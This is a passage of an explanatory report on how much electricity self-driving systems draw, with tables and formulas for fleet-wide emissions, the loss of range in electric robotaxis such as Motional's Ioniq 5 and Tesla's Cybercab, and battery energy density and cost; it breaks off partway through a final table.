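Computers for driver assistance draw much less. Peltonen cites reports of 70 to 150 watts for Tesla's HW3 and AI4 in normal driving. The label on AI4's housing gives a limit of 16 volts at 10 amps, or 160 watts, according to SemiAnalysis' *Tesla AI Capacity Expansion*. EVwire's *Tesla AI5 taped out Elon Musk shares first look photo* estimates 160 to 200 watts for AI4 and up to about 800 watts for the upcoming AI5 under heavy load.

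The only measurements in the table below come from researchers' bench tests. *EcoFusion* (2022) reports that an older NVIDIA car computer, the Drive PX2, drew an average of 45 watts while running perception networks.

| System | Power draw (watts) | What it covers | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise Bolt | 1,500–3,000 | Self-driving system | Estimated | InsideEVs |
| Waymo Jaguar | about 1,000 | Self-driving system | Estimated | InsideEVs |
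| Rivian Level 4 robotaxi | about 1,100 | Self-driving system | Targeted | InsideEVs |
| Industry working target | 500 | Self-driving system | Targeted | InsideEVs |
| Nio ET7 | over 800 | Computer | Estimated | Mobility Engineering |
| Tesla HW3 and AI4 | 70–150 | Computer, normal driving | Estimated | Peltonen |
| Tesla AI5 | up to 800 | Computer, heavy load | Estimated | EVwire |
| NVIDIA Drive PX2 | 45 | Computer, perception only | Measured | *EcoFusion* |
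| Oulu test bench | 108 | Computer, lidar and cameras | Measured | Peltonen |

Lucid's Kay Stepper told InsideEVs that the 500-watt target is shared across the industry and would halve today's requirement. Abuelsamid thinks the target is reasonable but doubts that carmakers will get much below it soon, because their models keep growing.

Tesla's robotaxis may already be below the target. They run on AI4 and have no lidar, so their computer and cameras together probably use 200 to 250 watts. Peltonen also cites an estimate of 800 to 1,000 watts for Tesla's "robotaxi"-level computing, but that can't be AI4, whose housing limits it to 160 watts. If Tesla can show that its cars are safe enough without a driver, a Level 4 system needs far less than 1 kilowatt. Otherwise, their power use is low because the computer isn't powerful enough for driverless operation.

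### Do researchers overstate the figure?

In *Debunking the Myth of High Consumption*, Augusto, Krug and colleagues (2024), of the DAI-Labor research group in Berlin, argue that academic forecasts overstate how much electricity self-driving systems use. They write that the forecasts extrapolate from hardware data sheets, simulations and test vehicles, while the vehicles that companies are bringing to market are more efficient. Engineers build test vehicles to try things out, often with general-purpose computers and more sensors than a product would need.

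Published power figures for systems that use NVIDIA's Orin chip differ by a factor of more than 20. *Energy-Efficient Autonomous Driving with Adaptive Perception and Robust Decision* (Xia, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives 800 watts for a computing platform that uses Orin, which matches Nio's four-chip computer. Peltonen measured 35 watts for a Jetson board with a single Orin. A forecaster could describe either figure as Orin's power draw, and choosing the wrong one could produce an error of that size.

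But Peltonen's number is too low for a self-driving car. The computer was reading sensor data and saving it to a disk, at 40 per cent processor load, and was not running any AI model. The whole setup drew 85 watts when idle and 108 under this load. It had one lidar and no backup computer, and it stood in a laboratory, where cooling is easy. The readings are also coarse, in steps of 2.35 watts (0.01 amps at the laboratory's 235 volts). Peltonen calls the results very preliminary.

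Gregory Keoleian, a sustainability researcher at the University of Michigan, had the opposite worry in IEEE Spectrum's *Exposing the Power Vampires in Self Driving Cars* (2018), that studies understated the power future systems would need, for example to handle more detailed maps. The drop from 1.5–3 kilowatts at Cruise to 1 kilowatt at Waymo supports the Berlin argument about test vehicles, while AI5's possible 800 watts supports Keoleian's concern about growth. The University of Michigan's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses a figure of roughly 1 kilowatt per vehicle, which is fair for today's robotaxis but probably too high for a camera-only private car.

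### Operations per watt

How much a computer can do within a fixed power budget depends on its efficiency, which engineers usually measure in trillions of operations per second (TOPS) per watt. Since a watt is one joule per second, a chip with 2 TOPS per watt performs 2 trillion operations per joule.

In *Data Centers on Wheels* (2022), MIT researchers Sudhakar, Sze and Karaman plotted this ratio for ten car chips made or announced for 2019 to 2025 and found that it doubled every 2.8 years. The fit is loose, with an R² of 0.52, so a chip's date accounts for only about half of the variation in efficiency (on a logarithmic scale). With so few points and so much scatter, the 95 per cent margin of error runs from a doubling every 1.6 years to one every 13.

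| Computer | Approximate year | Peak 8-bit TOPS | Watts | TOPS per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Pegasus | 2019 | 320 | 500 | 0.6 |
| Tesla HW3 | 2019 | 144 | about 100 | 1.4 |
| Nio, four Orin chips | 2022 | about 1,000 | over 800 | under 1.3 |
| Tesla AI4 | 2023 | 243–500 | 160–200 | 1.2–3.1 |
| NVIDIA Thor kit | 2025 | 1,000 | 350 | 2.9 |

Efficiency rose about 4.5-fold in the six years from Pegasus to Thor, almost exactly in line with the trend. It rose at most 2.2-fold in the four years from HW3 to AI4, below the 2.7-fold increase expected from the trend. Estimates of AI4's efficiency vary widely because SemiAnalysis calculates about 122 TOPS for each of its two chips, while other reports give 500 TOPS for the whole computer.

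NVIDIA's Jetson Thor, which came about three years after Orin, is about 1.75 times as energy-efficient at the same 8-bit precision, a gain slightly below the trend. NVIDIA's data sheet gives a figure of 3.5 because it compares Thor's 4-bit speed, which is double its 8-bit speed, with Orin's 8-bit speed. Rivian says its new computer has four times the computing power of its Orin-based one and uses 50 per cent more electricity, which would make it about 2.7 times as energy-efficient.

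How much more efficient AI5 is than AI4 depends on how much power it draws. EVwire reports that one AI5 chip does about five times as much useful work as AI4's two chips combined. At 800 watts, AI5 would use four to five times as much power as AI4, so it would be hardly more efficient. At the 250 watts Tesla is aiming for in favourable conditions, it would do three to four times as much work per watt. Musk expects AI5 to deliver two to three times the performance per watt of NVIDIA's products, according to *Tesla doubles down on custom AI chips* (Lee, 2026).

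TOPS per watt has the same weakness as TOPS. A chip draws power even while it waits for data from memory, and moving that data also takes energy. Better software can therefore save as much as a better chip. Sina's *马斯克：特斯拉AI4芯片潜力还没榨干，AI5先给Optimus人形机器人用* (2026) reports that Musk told shareholders Tesla's driving software runs about ten times more efficiently on AI4 than in early 2025. He attributes the gain to more computing during training. The extra training uses electricity in a data centre, but Tesla trains a model once and then runs it in every car.

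Tesla used the saving to run a model with ten times as many parameters. Sudhakar and colleagues expect this pattern. If engineers halve the time a network takes to run, they may run it twice as often to make the car safer, which leaves the power draw unchanged.

A car's computer could also do less processing when driving conditions are easy. The system designed by Xia and colleagues switches to a smaller perception model and processes fewer frames in light traffic and good weather. If it can't reliably judge how hard a scene is, it treats the scene as the hardest kind. Xia and colleagues calculated that this cut the energy used for perception by a factor of 1.9 to 3.5. They counted operations and assumed the efficiency of a desktop graphics card, so a real car might save less. The computer and its cooling would still have to be large enough for the hardest scenes.

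### A billion self-driving cars

Sudhakar and colleagues also asked what would happen if most of the world's cars had such computers. They used the formula

G = αNPQI

where G is the greenhouse gas emitted each year in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, N the number of cars, P the average power of the computer in watts, Q the hours driven per day, and I the grams emitted per kilowatt-hour of electricity. The constant α, 3.65 × 10⁻⁷, converts the units and multiplies by 365 days. For a billion cars with 840-watt computers, each driving an hour a day on average electricity:

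3.65 × 10⁻⁷ × 1,000,000,000 × 840 × 1 × 471 = 144 million tonnes

This is about what the researchers estimate all the world's data centres emitted in 2018, and it is where their 840-watt threshold comes from.

Since nobody knows the true inputs, they also ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which calculated the result a million times with randomly drawn inputs to show the range of outcomes. They set the number of self-driving cars at a chosen share of 1.2 billion vehicles, up to 95 per cent. Driving time averaged 0.79 hours a day, with 95 per cent of draws within about 40 per cent of that average.

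The computer's power use was the hardest input to model because companies keep their software secret. The researchers timed a perception network on a desktop graphics card, measured the card's power, and adjusted the result to Orin's efficiency. They then multiplied the energy per image by the number of cameras and the frames per second. In the lightest version, cars averaged eight cameras, ten perception tasks and 60 frames a second. At 95 per cent adoption, average emissions were about twice those of data centres in 2018, which implies that each car's computer drew roughly 1.8 kilowatts.

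Onboard computers would have to draw less than about 0.7 kilowatts for emissions to stay below the 2018 level in 90 per cent of Sudhakar and colleagues' scenarios. They give the limit as 1.2 kilowatts, but they seem to have misread their own result. Their graph shows that, among scenarios in which emissions exactly equal the 2018 level, 90 per cent have computers that draw less than 1.2 kilowatts. Putting their average inputs into the formula gives a break-even point of about 0.9 kilowatts, and a limit that holds in 90 per cent of scenarios should be lower than that. At 1.2 kilowatts, emissions would exceed the 2018 level in most scenarios.

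### The forecast for 2050

In the study's high-adoption scenario, self-driving cars reach 95 per cent of the market by 2050, their computing workload doubles every three years, and electricity becomes 1.5 per cent cleaner each year. Chip efficiency would then have to double every 1.1 years to bring emissions from onboard computing in 2050 down to those of data centres in 2018. Keeping them under 1 per cent of the world's 2019 emissions would require a doubling every 1.4 years.

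Over 25 years, chip efficiency would grow about 7 million-fold if it doubled every 1.1 years, and about 490-fold on the existing trend of doubling every 2.8 years. The workload grows about 320-fold, so efficiency would grow slightly faster than the workload on the existing trend. A new car's system that needs 1,000 watts in 2025 would need about 660 in 2050. Two billion such cars, driving 0.9 hours a day on the cleaner electricity, would emit about 140 million tonnes a year, the same as data centres in 2018.

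The study's requirement is probably so much stricter because its modelled computers start out drawing more power, and perhaps because older cars keep their older chips. The 1.1-year figure is therefore a poor guide to what a fleet starting at 1 kilowatt per car would need. Emissions could still rise a great deal if workloads grow faster than chips improve.

### How large is that amount of electricity?

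The self-driving systems in a billion cars would use 365 billion kilowatt-hours (365 terawatt-hours) a year if each system drew 1 kilowatt and each car drove for an hour a day.

| Average draw per car | Electricity for a billion cars |
|---|---|
| 500 watts | 183 TWh |
| 840 watts | 307 TWh |
| 1,000 watts | 365 TWh |
| 1,200 watts | 438 TWh |

Data centres used an estimated 205 TWh in 2018, about 1 per cent of the world's electricity. The fleet with 840-watt computers would use about 50 per cent more, not the same amount, as InsideEVs reports. Its emissions would still equal those of data centres, because the study's emissions figure for data centres implies dirtier electricity than the world average it applies to cars. The fleet would match data centres' electricity use if each computer drew about 560 watts, which is close to the industry's target.

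Data centres use much more electricity now than in 2018, mainly because of AI, so their 2018 consumption equals only part of what they use today. Cars also use much more electricity to move than to compute. Peltonen gives 15 to 20 kilowatt-hours per 100 kilometres for an electric car. At that rate, a billion cars covering 40 kilometres a day would need 2,200 to 2,900 TWh a year for driving, six to eight times as much as for their 1-kilowatt systems.

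The computer uses a larger share of the car's energy in slow traffic and in efficient cars. Tesla's Cybercab uses 165 watt-hours a mile (Shahan, 2026, *Tesla Cybercab Is Super Efficient*), so it needs about 4.1 kilowatts to drive at 25 miles an hour. A 1-kilowatt computer would add about a quarter to that. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimates that current Level 4 systems use 20 to 30 per cent of a vehicle's total energy, and expects the next generation to be 40 to 60 per cent more efficient.

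Changes in how people travel could affect energy use more than the computers do. Forecasts in the University of Michigan's factsheet for the effect of self-driving cars on energy use in road transport range from a 40 per cent fall to a 105 per cent rise. Smoother driving and smaller vehicles would save energy, but cheaper and easier travel would encourage more trips. The study by Sudhakar and colleagues also leaves out the energy used to run the sensors, make the hardware and train the models.

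Self-driving systems would use little electricity if only robotaxis had them. Berg Insight forecasts 1.53 million robotaxis in 2036, which would use about 11 TWh a year if each ran a 1-kilowatt system for 20 hours a day. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, this would cost an operator $3 per car per day, or about 17 cents for each of the 18 rides a Waymo gives daily. The operator loses more money if the car has to stop working to recharge.

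## How much driving range does the system cost?

A self-driving system that draws 1 kilowatt reduces an electric car's range by about 5 per cent on a motorway and about 25 per cent in slow city traffic. The loss is greater in the city because the system draws the same power at any speed, so it uses more energy per kilometre when the car moves slowly.

### The range formula

A car's range is the energy in its battery divided by the energy it uses per kilometre. Some of that energy moves the car and some runs the self-driving system. A 1,000-watt system uses 10 watt-hours per kilometre if the car covers 100 kilometres in an hour, and 50 if it covers only 20. So

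range = E ÷ (e + P/v)

where E is the battery's energy in watt-hours, e the energy needed to drive one kilometre, P the system's power draw in watts, and v the average speed in kilometres per hour. A car with a 75 kWh battery might need 180 watt-hours per kilometre at a steady 100 km/h. With a 1-kilowatt system, its range is

75,000 ÷ (180 + 1,000/100) = 395 km

instead of 417. In slow traffic at 20 km/h, moving the car might take only 150 watt-hours per kilometre, and the range is

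75,000 ÷ (150 + 1,000/20) = 375 km

instead of 500.

| Average speed | Driving energy (Wh/km) | Range without system (km) | Loss at 1,000 watts | Loss at 500 watts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km/h | 180 | 417 | 5% | 3% |
| 40 km/h | 150 | 500 | 14% | 8% |
| 20 km/h | 150 | 500 | 25% | 14% |

A bigger battery increases the car's range, but the system still reduces that range by the same percentage.

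The average speed has to include time spent standing still. A car parked for an hour with its system running uses 1 kWh, enough to drive nearly 7 kilometres in the city. Waymo's cars in California each drive roughly 170 miles (274 kilometres) a day. If their systems run for 20 hours a day, the average speed is 14 km/h, and a car that needs 150 watt-hours per kilometre for driving loses a third of its range. An operator could reduce this loss by switching off most of the system in idle cars.

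Peltonen writes that a 1,000-watt system adds 5 per cent to a car's energy use, without giving a speed. The figure is based on a car that uses 15 to 20 kWh per 100 kilometres, so it holds only if the car covers that distance in one hour. At 20 km/h, the same trip takes five hours and the system adds 25 to 33 per cent.

### Could the loss be more than half?

Ford once planned to put its self-driving technology in hybrid cars first. Its tests had found that the computers and sensors could cut an electric car's range by more than 50 per cent, according to BusinessWorld's *Why the cars of our self-driving future will be electric*. To halve the range, the system must use as much energy as driving does. Based on the figures in the table, that means drawing 3 kilowatts at 20 km/h and 18 kilowatts at 100 km/h. Some early test cars drew 3 kilowatts or more, so Ford's figure is believable for test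 equipment in slow traffic, but not on a motorway.

Mohan, Sripad and colleagues (2020), in *Trade-Offs between Automation and Light Vehicle Electrification*, estimated the loss with a computer model. For every second of a journey, the model calculates the power needed to accelerate the car, push it through the air and overcome the friction of the road:

power at the wheels = (ma + ½ρCAv² + μmg) × v

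Here m is the car's mass, a its acceleration and v its speed. The middle term is air resistance, or drag, which depends on air density (ρ), the car's frontal area (A) and its drag coefficient (C), a measure of how streamlined it is. In the last term, μ is the rolling resistance of the tyres and g the strength of gravity. The model adds the power for computers and sensors and repeats the journey until the battery is empty.

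*Technology Policy Challenges of Electric and Automated Vehicles* (Mohan, 2022) describes a simulation of a Tesla Model 3 with an 80 kWh battery and a range of 310 miles. The car followed two standard speed records, one for city driving and one for a mix of city streets and faster roads. Nobody knew what equipment self-driving cars would end up with, so the researchers used a Monte Carlo simulation with inputs drawn from wide ranges.

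| Input | Lowest | Highest | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 150 watts | 1,000 watts | Tesla's claim for its own computer; higher published estimates |
| Sensors and communications | 30 watts | 150 watts | A few small sensors; two large spinning lidars with radars and cameras |
| Extra drag from a roof lidar | 15% | 40% | Wind-tunnel tests of a taxi sign and other objects on car roofs |
| Energy saved by smoother driving | 5% | 25% | Earlier studies |

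The model also includes the equipment's weight. It treats a car with a lidar built into its bodywork like a car with no lidar, because neither has extra drag.

| Roads | Roof lidar | Median change in range | Middle 90 per cent of simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Yes | −9% | −16% to −1% |
| Mixed | No | −4% | −11% to +5% |
| City | Yes | −14% | −22% to −4% |
| City | No | −11% | −19% to 0% |

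These results come from the abridged version of the study in Mohan's thesis. The version in *Nature Energy* summarises them as a loss of range of 5 to 10 per cent in suburban driving and 10 to 15 per cent in the city. It concludes that self-driving cars need not be hybrids if carmakers can build efficient computers and streamlined sensors. This is more cautious than the preprint, *Automation is no barrier to light vehicle electrification*, which called the penalty minor.

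The extra charging shortens the battery's life only slightly. In the median case with a roof lidar, the battery fell to 80 per cent of its original capacity 5,500 miles sooner, a 5 per cent shorter life. Mohan also estimates that the loss of range is equivalent to one or two years of progress in batteries, whose energy per kilogram was growing by about 5 per cent a year.

### Updating the estimate

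The study's typical computer is too small for a current robotaxi. The middle of its range is 575 watts, or 665 with sensors, while today's robotaxis use about 1,000 in total. Mohan's results for individual designs make it possible to adjust for this. Each extra 350 watts of computing adds 15 watt-hours per mile on the mixed route and 19 in the city. These are almost exactly the amounts the range formula predicts for the two routes' average speeds of about 25 and 20 miles an hour. (The thesis elsewhere puts the cost of another 100 watts at only 1 per cent of range, but these results imply nearly 2 per cent on mixed roads and 2.6 in the city.)

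At 1,000 watts in total, and with smoother driving saving 10 per cent, the simulated Model 3 would lose about 8 per cent of its range on mixed roads and 14 per cent in the city. A roof lidar that raised drag by a quarter would increase the losses to about 12 and 17 per cent, still well below Ford's figure of 50 per cent.

A private buyer may care more about the lost range than a taxi company does. Parth Vaishnav, who co-wrote the study, said researchers still had to find out whether the loss would affect what people choose to buy (Brewer, 2020, *The Electric Future of Autonomous Vehicles*).

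### Drag from roof sensors

Drag matters most on fast roads, because it grows with the square of speed. Tesla (2026) gives the resistance of its two-seat robotaxi, the Cybercab, in an application to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In pounds of force, with v in miles per hour, it is

17.24 − 0.0036v + 0.01289v²

The last term is mostly drag, which makes up 76 per cent of the car's resistance at 65 miles an hour but only 23 per cent at 20. Sensors that raised drag by a quarter would increase total resistance by 19 per cent at 65 miles an hour and 6 per cent at 20.

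A 2018 study by the University of Michigan and Ford found that drag could determine whether self-driving saved energy. As IEEE Spectrum reports, the researchers modelled petrol and electric versions of the Ford Focus with three sets of self-driving equipment. The small and medium sets, which resembled those on a Tesla Model S and Ford's own test car, weighed 17 to 22 kilograms and raised the car's power needs by 2.8 to 4.0 per cent. Better driving more than offset this increase, and the car's lifetime energy use fell by 6 to 9 per cent. With a large set like that on Waymo's old Pacifica minivan, energy use rose by 5 per cent, mainly because of drag from the roof sensors.

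The study probably overestimated both the energy penalty of sensors and the savings from automated driving. Its senior author, Gregory Keoleian, expected carmakers to streamline even large sets of sensors, and some have begun to. InsideEVs reports that the lidar on Rivian's R2 will fit within the roofline. But the predicted savings came partly from cars driving in close groups, which reduces drag on motorways and congestion at junctions. A robotaxi surrounded by human drivers gets little of that benefit.

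### Savings from smoother driving

A self-driving car can save energy by accelerating gently and braking early, even if it is electric, because an electric car recovers only some of its energy when it brakes. The updated range losses for a Model 3 with no roof lidar, 8 per cent on mixed roads and 14 per cent in the city, assume a 10 per cent saving from this smoother driving. Without it, the losses would be about 15 and 21 per cent.

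Mohan and colleagues simulated this saving by mathematically smoothing the recorded speeds until the model's energy use fell by the chosen amount. They did not measure it on a self-driving car. At the higher savings, the simulated car sometimes kept rolling where the original had stopped, as if it had run a red light. Making it stop hardly changed the estimated range, but a real car also has to respond to traffic, for example by braking when the vehicle ahead brakes hard.

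Slower driving may save less energy than it appears to, because the computer runs for longer. *Energy-Aware Lane Planning for Connected Electric Vehicles in Urban Traffic* (2025) describes a test in which a real Hyundai Ioniq 5 drove among simulated traffic, using software that chose lanes and speeds to save energy and had no minimum speed. One of the paper's measures, "motion energy", excludes the electronics. If gentler driving lowers a car's average speed from 25 to 20 miles an hour, a 1-kilowatt system uses 50 watt-hours per mile instead of 40. The extra 10 watt-hours cancel about half of a 10 per cent saving in the simulated Model 3.

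The most efficient speed therefore depends on how much power the computer draws. Assuming the motor wastes about an eighth of its energy, Tesla's resistance figures imply that the Cybercab would use the least energy per mile at a steady 15 miles an hour with 200 watts of electronics running, and at about 26 miles an hour with 1,000 watts.

### The Motional Ioniq 5

The largest officially recorded loss of range is much greater than these models predict. The EPA rates the Ioniq 5 robotaxi that Hyundai built for its self-driving company, Motional, at 168 miles, 45 per cent less than the 303 miles for a consumer version. InsideEVs attributes the difference to the heavy power use of the sensors and computers.

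Argonne National Laboratory's *D3 2023 Hyundai Ioniq5* lists a 77.4 kWh battery. If both cars had that battery, the robotaxi would use 205 watt-hours more per mile than the other car. For electronics alone to account for the difference, the system would have to draw about 4 kilowatts at the EPA city test's average speed of 19.6 miles an hour, or about 10 kilowatts at the highway test's average of 48.3 miles an hour. Both figures are implausibly high for this car.

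Part of the gap in range comes from the robotaxi's smaller battery. Straight lists battery options of 58 and 72.6 kWh in *Motional's Hyundai Ioniq 5 robotaxi ready for the streets*, and the official ratings suggest the robotaxi has the larger one. *2025 Hyundai Ioniq 5 Robo taxi*, from California's DriveClean guide to clean cars, gives its consumption as 47 kWh per 100 miles, including charging losses, so a full charge takes about 79 kWh from the socket. The official *2024 Hyundai Ioniq 5* listing gives 29 kWh per 100 miles for the consumer car, or about 88 kWh for 303 miles. With equal batteries, the robotaxi's range would be about 38 per cent shorter than the consumer car's, rather than 45 per cent.

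The separate city and highway ratings help show where the rest of the energy goes. The comparison below uses DriveClean's figures for the 2026 consumer car, which are close to those for 2024. Two corrections convert the ratings to the energy that left the battery in the test. Vlad (2026) explains in *Tesla Cybercab's full specs are now out* that the EPA usually multiplies test ranges by about 0.7 to reflect real driving. Charging also wastes energy, about 14 per cent in the Cybercab's test.

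| | City test | Highway test |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi rating (kWh per 100 miles) | 46 | 49 |
| Consumer car rating (kWh per 100 miles) | 26 | 34 |
| Gap at the battery, after corrections (Wh per mile) | 120 | 90 |
| Average speed (miles per hour) | 19.6 | 48.3 |
| Power draw that would explain the whole gap | 2.4 kW | 4.4 kW |

The system can't draw 2.4 kilowatts in the city test and 4.4 in the highway test, so the electronics can't be the only cause of the gap. The most likely other cause is drag, which adds most to energy use at high speed. Motional says the car has more than 30 sensors, prominently displayed across its exterior. A power draw of about 2 kilowatts and 40 to 50 per cent more drag would fit both tests. The electronics would then account for about four-fifths of the city gap and less than half of the highway gap.

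Extra weight can account for only a little of the added energy use. It adds roughly the same amount per mile in both tests. If weight and power draw were the only causes, the power draw would be about 1 kilowatt, and the weight would have to add 70 watt-hours per mile, nearly half of the consumer car's total use in the city test. That would require well over a tonne of equipment.

Test rules may also have widened the gap. Carmakers can run additional tests to earn a milder correction than 0.7, which is more worthwhile for a popular consumer model than for a small taxi fleet. The EPA tests cars on rollers at set speeds, so a car can complete the tests with its self-driving system off. If Motional's system was off, drag, weight and test rules would have to account for the whole gap. The estimate of 2 kilowatts is therefore uncertain, although it matches other early systems, such as the one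 in Cruise's Bolt. Even if it is right, the 168-mile rating is a poor guide to the range of a newer car whose system draws half as much power and has fewer protruding sensors.

### Newer robotaxis

Tesla's application gives the Cybercab a city range of 418 miles before correction. The car used about 110 watt-hours per mile in the city parts of the test, and at that rate the 46 kWh its battery delivered would last 418 miles. The highway range is 375 miles. Weighting the two ranges 55 per cent city and 45 per cent highway, as the EPA usually does, and multiplying by 0.7 gives about 279 miles. This agrees with the certified consumption of 165 watt-hours per mile, which newmobility.news' *Tesla Cybercab certified as the most efficient EV ever built* (2026) compares with 230 for the previous record holder, the Lucid Air Pure. Vlad treats 418 miles as the combined range and so expects a higher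 official rating of about 292 miles.

There is no consumer version of the Cybercab to compare it with, but the test gives a clue to how much power its self-driving system draws. At 110 watt-hours per mile and 19.6 miles an hour, the whole car averaged only 2.2 kilowatts. A 1-kilowatt self-driving system would have used nearly half of that, so Tesla's either draws much less or was not running during the test.

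At 20 km/h, a 1-kilowatt system would take about a third of the Cybercab's range. A 250-watt system, closer to what Tesla's system probably uses, would take 11 per cent. Lucid hopes its Lunar robotaxi concept will travel up to 6 miles per kWh, which would give 330 miles from a 55 kWh battery. At an average of 20 mph, a 1-kilowatt system would reduce that to about 254 miles, and a system that met the industry's 500-watt target would reduce it to about 287.

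Waymo's new Ojai van has no published official US range. InsideEVs reports that its battery is believed to hold 76 kWh, while CleanTechnica's *Waymo Imports 3,200 Zeekr Robotaxis Despite Super High Tariffs* (2026) gives 93 kWh and predicts plenty of range because the van will drive slowly. Low speeds reduce the energy needed for driving but increase the computer's share of energy use. If the van needs 200 watt-hours per kilometre to drive, draws another kilowatt for its self-driving system, and averages the 14 km/h estimated for Waymo's present cars, its range would be about 280 kilometres with the smaller battery and 340 with the larger one. Waymo's cars in California drive about 274 kilometres a day, so the smaller battery would be almost empty after a day's driving.

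## Do self-driving cars need batteries with higher energy density?

In 2017 Mary Gustanski, technology chief of the powertrain division at the parts maker Delphi, predicted that self-driving cars would have to be plug-in hybrids, with a petrol engine as well as a battery, until chipmakers drastically cut the power the cars' computers needed. Sam Jaffe of the research firm Cairn agreed, and expected taxi companies to want the engine for extra range and so that the computers would use less of the battery. Ford's Jim Farley told investors that a purely electric car "is really restrictive for your business", according to CleanTechnica's *Autonomous Cars Have Shorter Range Due To High Power Consumption By Computers*.

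The forecasters' estimates of the power draw were about right. The technology chief of BorgWarner, another parts maker, spoke of adding "a couple thousand" watts, within the range later estimated for Cruise's Bolt. Waymo's first driverless taxis, Chrysler Pacifica minivans, were plug-in hybrids. But Cruise carried passengers on battery power alone, even with its inefficient system, and Waymo replaced the minivans with electric Jaguars. The American company May Mobility still carries paying passengers in hybrid Toyota Sienna minivans, but most of today's commercial robotaxis are battery-electric, as are the models Lucid and Rivian are preparing for Uber. The batteries of the early 2020s were therefore good enough for a city taxi, though denser ones could make it cheaper to run.

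### Cells, packs and weight

A battery pack has a lower energy density than its cells because the supporting parts around them add weight but store no energy. If the cells store 200 Wh/kg and make up three-quarters of the pack's weight, the pack stores 150 Wh/kg.

*From Cell to Pack* (2025), a Technical University of Munich study of 145 electric models launched between 2020 and 2024, found that packs with lithium iron phosphate (LFP) cells stored 125 to 145 Wh/kg, while packs with nickel manganese cobalt (NMC) cells stored 140 to 180 Wh/kg. The gap is wider between the cells themselves. It narrows at the pack level because LFP packs need fewer supporting parts, and many carmakers put LFP cells straight into the pack instead of grouping them in boxes first. The study also found that raising the cells' energy density raises the pack's by a smaller proportion, because the supporting parts then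 make up more of the pack's weight.

A heavier battery also takes more energy to move, so adding battery creates a need for still more battery. Suppose each extra kilogram adds 0.045 watt-hours per kilometre, a rough allowance for tyre friction and the energy lost in braking. The battery energy needed for a day without charging is then

E = (Re + Pt) ÷ (1 − kR/d)

where R is the distance in kilometres, e the energy per kilometre for the car without its battery, P the self-driving system's power draw, t the hours it runs, k the 0.045 watt-hours and d the pack's energy density. For the 274 kilometres that a Waymo car drives daily in California, and a pack storing 150 Wh/kg, the last bracket is 0.92. Each kilowatt-hour of demand therefore requires 1.09 kWh of battery.

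The formula has a hard limit at about 3,300 kilometres between charges, where the term in brackets reaches zero and the battery would spend all its energy moving its own mass. City taxis drive less than a tenth of that distance in a day.

### Batteries in 2026

The cell figures below come from the IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026*, and the measured pack figures come from the Munich study. The sodium-ion pack figure is an estimate that assumes cells make up three-quarters of the pack's weight.

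| Battery | Latest cells (Wh/kg) | Packs (Wh/kg) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFP | up to 205 | 125–145 | On sale; over 55% of electric vehicle batteries in 2025 |
| NMC | up to 265 | 140–180 | On sale; common in Europe |
| Sodium-ion | up to 175 | about 130 | On sale in small numbers |
| All-solid-state | no product figure | none | Prototypes |

LFP contains no nickel or cobalt, which makes it cheaper. The energy density of the best LFP cells has hardly risen since 2024, when the Chinese battery maker CATL announced one at 205 Wh/kg. But *China's cheap LFP batteries close the gap with NMC* (newmobility.news, 2026) reports that cells above 200 Wh/kg are moving from flagship products towards ordinary cars. A pack with 205 Wh/kg cells making up three-quarters of its weight would store about 154 Wh/kg, as much as many of the NMC packs in the Munich data.

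Sodium-ion cells use no lithium and keep about 90 per cent of their capacity at −40°C. But they take up more space, and the IEA expects an average SUV to have a range of up to 350 kilometres with them, compared with 400 to 600 with lithium-ion. Factories can make only about 1 per cent as many sodium-ion cells as lithium-ion ones.

In a solid-state battery, a solid rather than a liquid carries charge between a cell's electrodes. "Semi-solid" versions are already on sale, but the designs that promise the largest improvements in safety are still prototypes. BYD plans to sell its first car with an all-solid-state battery from 2027 and to start mass production in 2030, while Toyota aims to have a first car by 2028. The IEA expects these batteries to remain limited to premium cars until the first half of the 2030s.

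Laboratory records for energy density are a poor guide to which batteries suit a taxi, because the cells that set them can wear out quickly. ArenaEV, a car news site, describes a cell that stored 600 Wh/kg but fell to 80 per cent of its capacity after 180 charge cycles. A robotaxi using one full charge a day would reach that point in about six months.

Over the past decade, the average battery pack's energy density rose by about 60 per cent and its price fell by about 75 per cent, according to the IEA's *Ultra-fast charging batteries* (2026). Density therefore rose by an average of 4.8 per cent a year, which would double it in about 15 years.

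Battery prices have stopped falling for now. According to Kothari's *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time*, the research firm BloombergNEF puts the average electric vehicle pack at $104 per kilowatt-hour in 2026, 2 per cent more than in 2025. Across all uses, including grid storage, the average is $145 in North America, $130 in Europe and $88 in China. BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) has the latest averages by chemistry, $81 for LFP and $128 for NMC. Grid storage accounts for part of that difference, because it mostly uses LFP and can accept cheaper, less dense packs.

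### A robotaxi's shift

A self-driving system that draws 1 kilowatt uses 20 kWh over a 20-hour shift. Supplying that energy takes 118 kilograms of battery at 170 Wh/kg. For the packs in the Munich data, the weight ranges from 111 kilograms for the best NMC pack to 160 for the least dense LFP pack, roughly the weight of one or two adult passengers. Carrying that weight requires about 9 per cent more battery.

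Space could be a bigger problem in a small car. The packs in the study stored between 110 and 305 watt-hours per litre, so 20 kWh of battery capacity would take up 66 to 182 litres.

The extra 20 kWh of battery capacity costs about $2,100 at the average battery price for electric vehicles, or $2,900 at the North American average. If the car recharges during its shift instead, a charger averaging 100 kW replaces that energy in 12 minutes, or 1 per cent of the shift, not counting the drive to the charger.

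DIGITIMES' estimate of the American market implies that each robotaxi earns about $117,000 a year, or $16 an hour over 20-hour days. At that rate, twelve minutes off the road each day would cost at most about $3.20 in fares, and the $2,900 battery would take about two and a half years to pay for itself. It would take much longer if the car could charge when few people want a ride. The larger battery lets the operator delay charging until a quiet hour, but it does not reduce the amount of charging.

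### From Cruise's Bolt to Lucid's Lunar

A car's efficiency affects how much battery it needs much more than energy density does. The table compares several robotaxis over a 20-hour shift in which each drives 170 miles, as Waymo's cars do. The figures for Cruise's Bolt are based on an assumed efficiency of 4 miles per kilowatt-hour, excluding the energy used by its self-driving system.

| Car and system power | Battery (kWh) | Driving (kWh) | System (kWh) | Full charges per shift |
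|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise Bolt, 2 kW | 60 | 43 | 40 | 1.4 |
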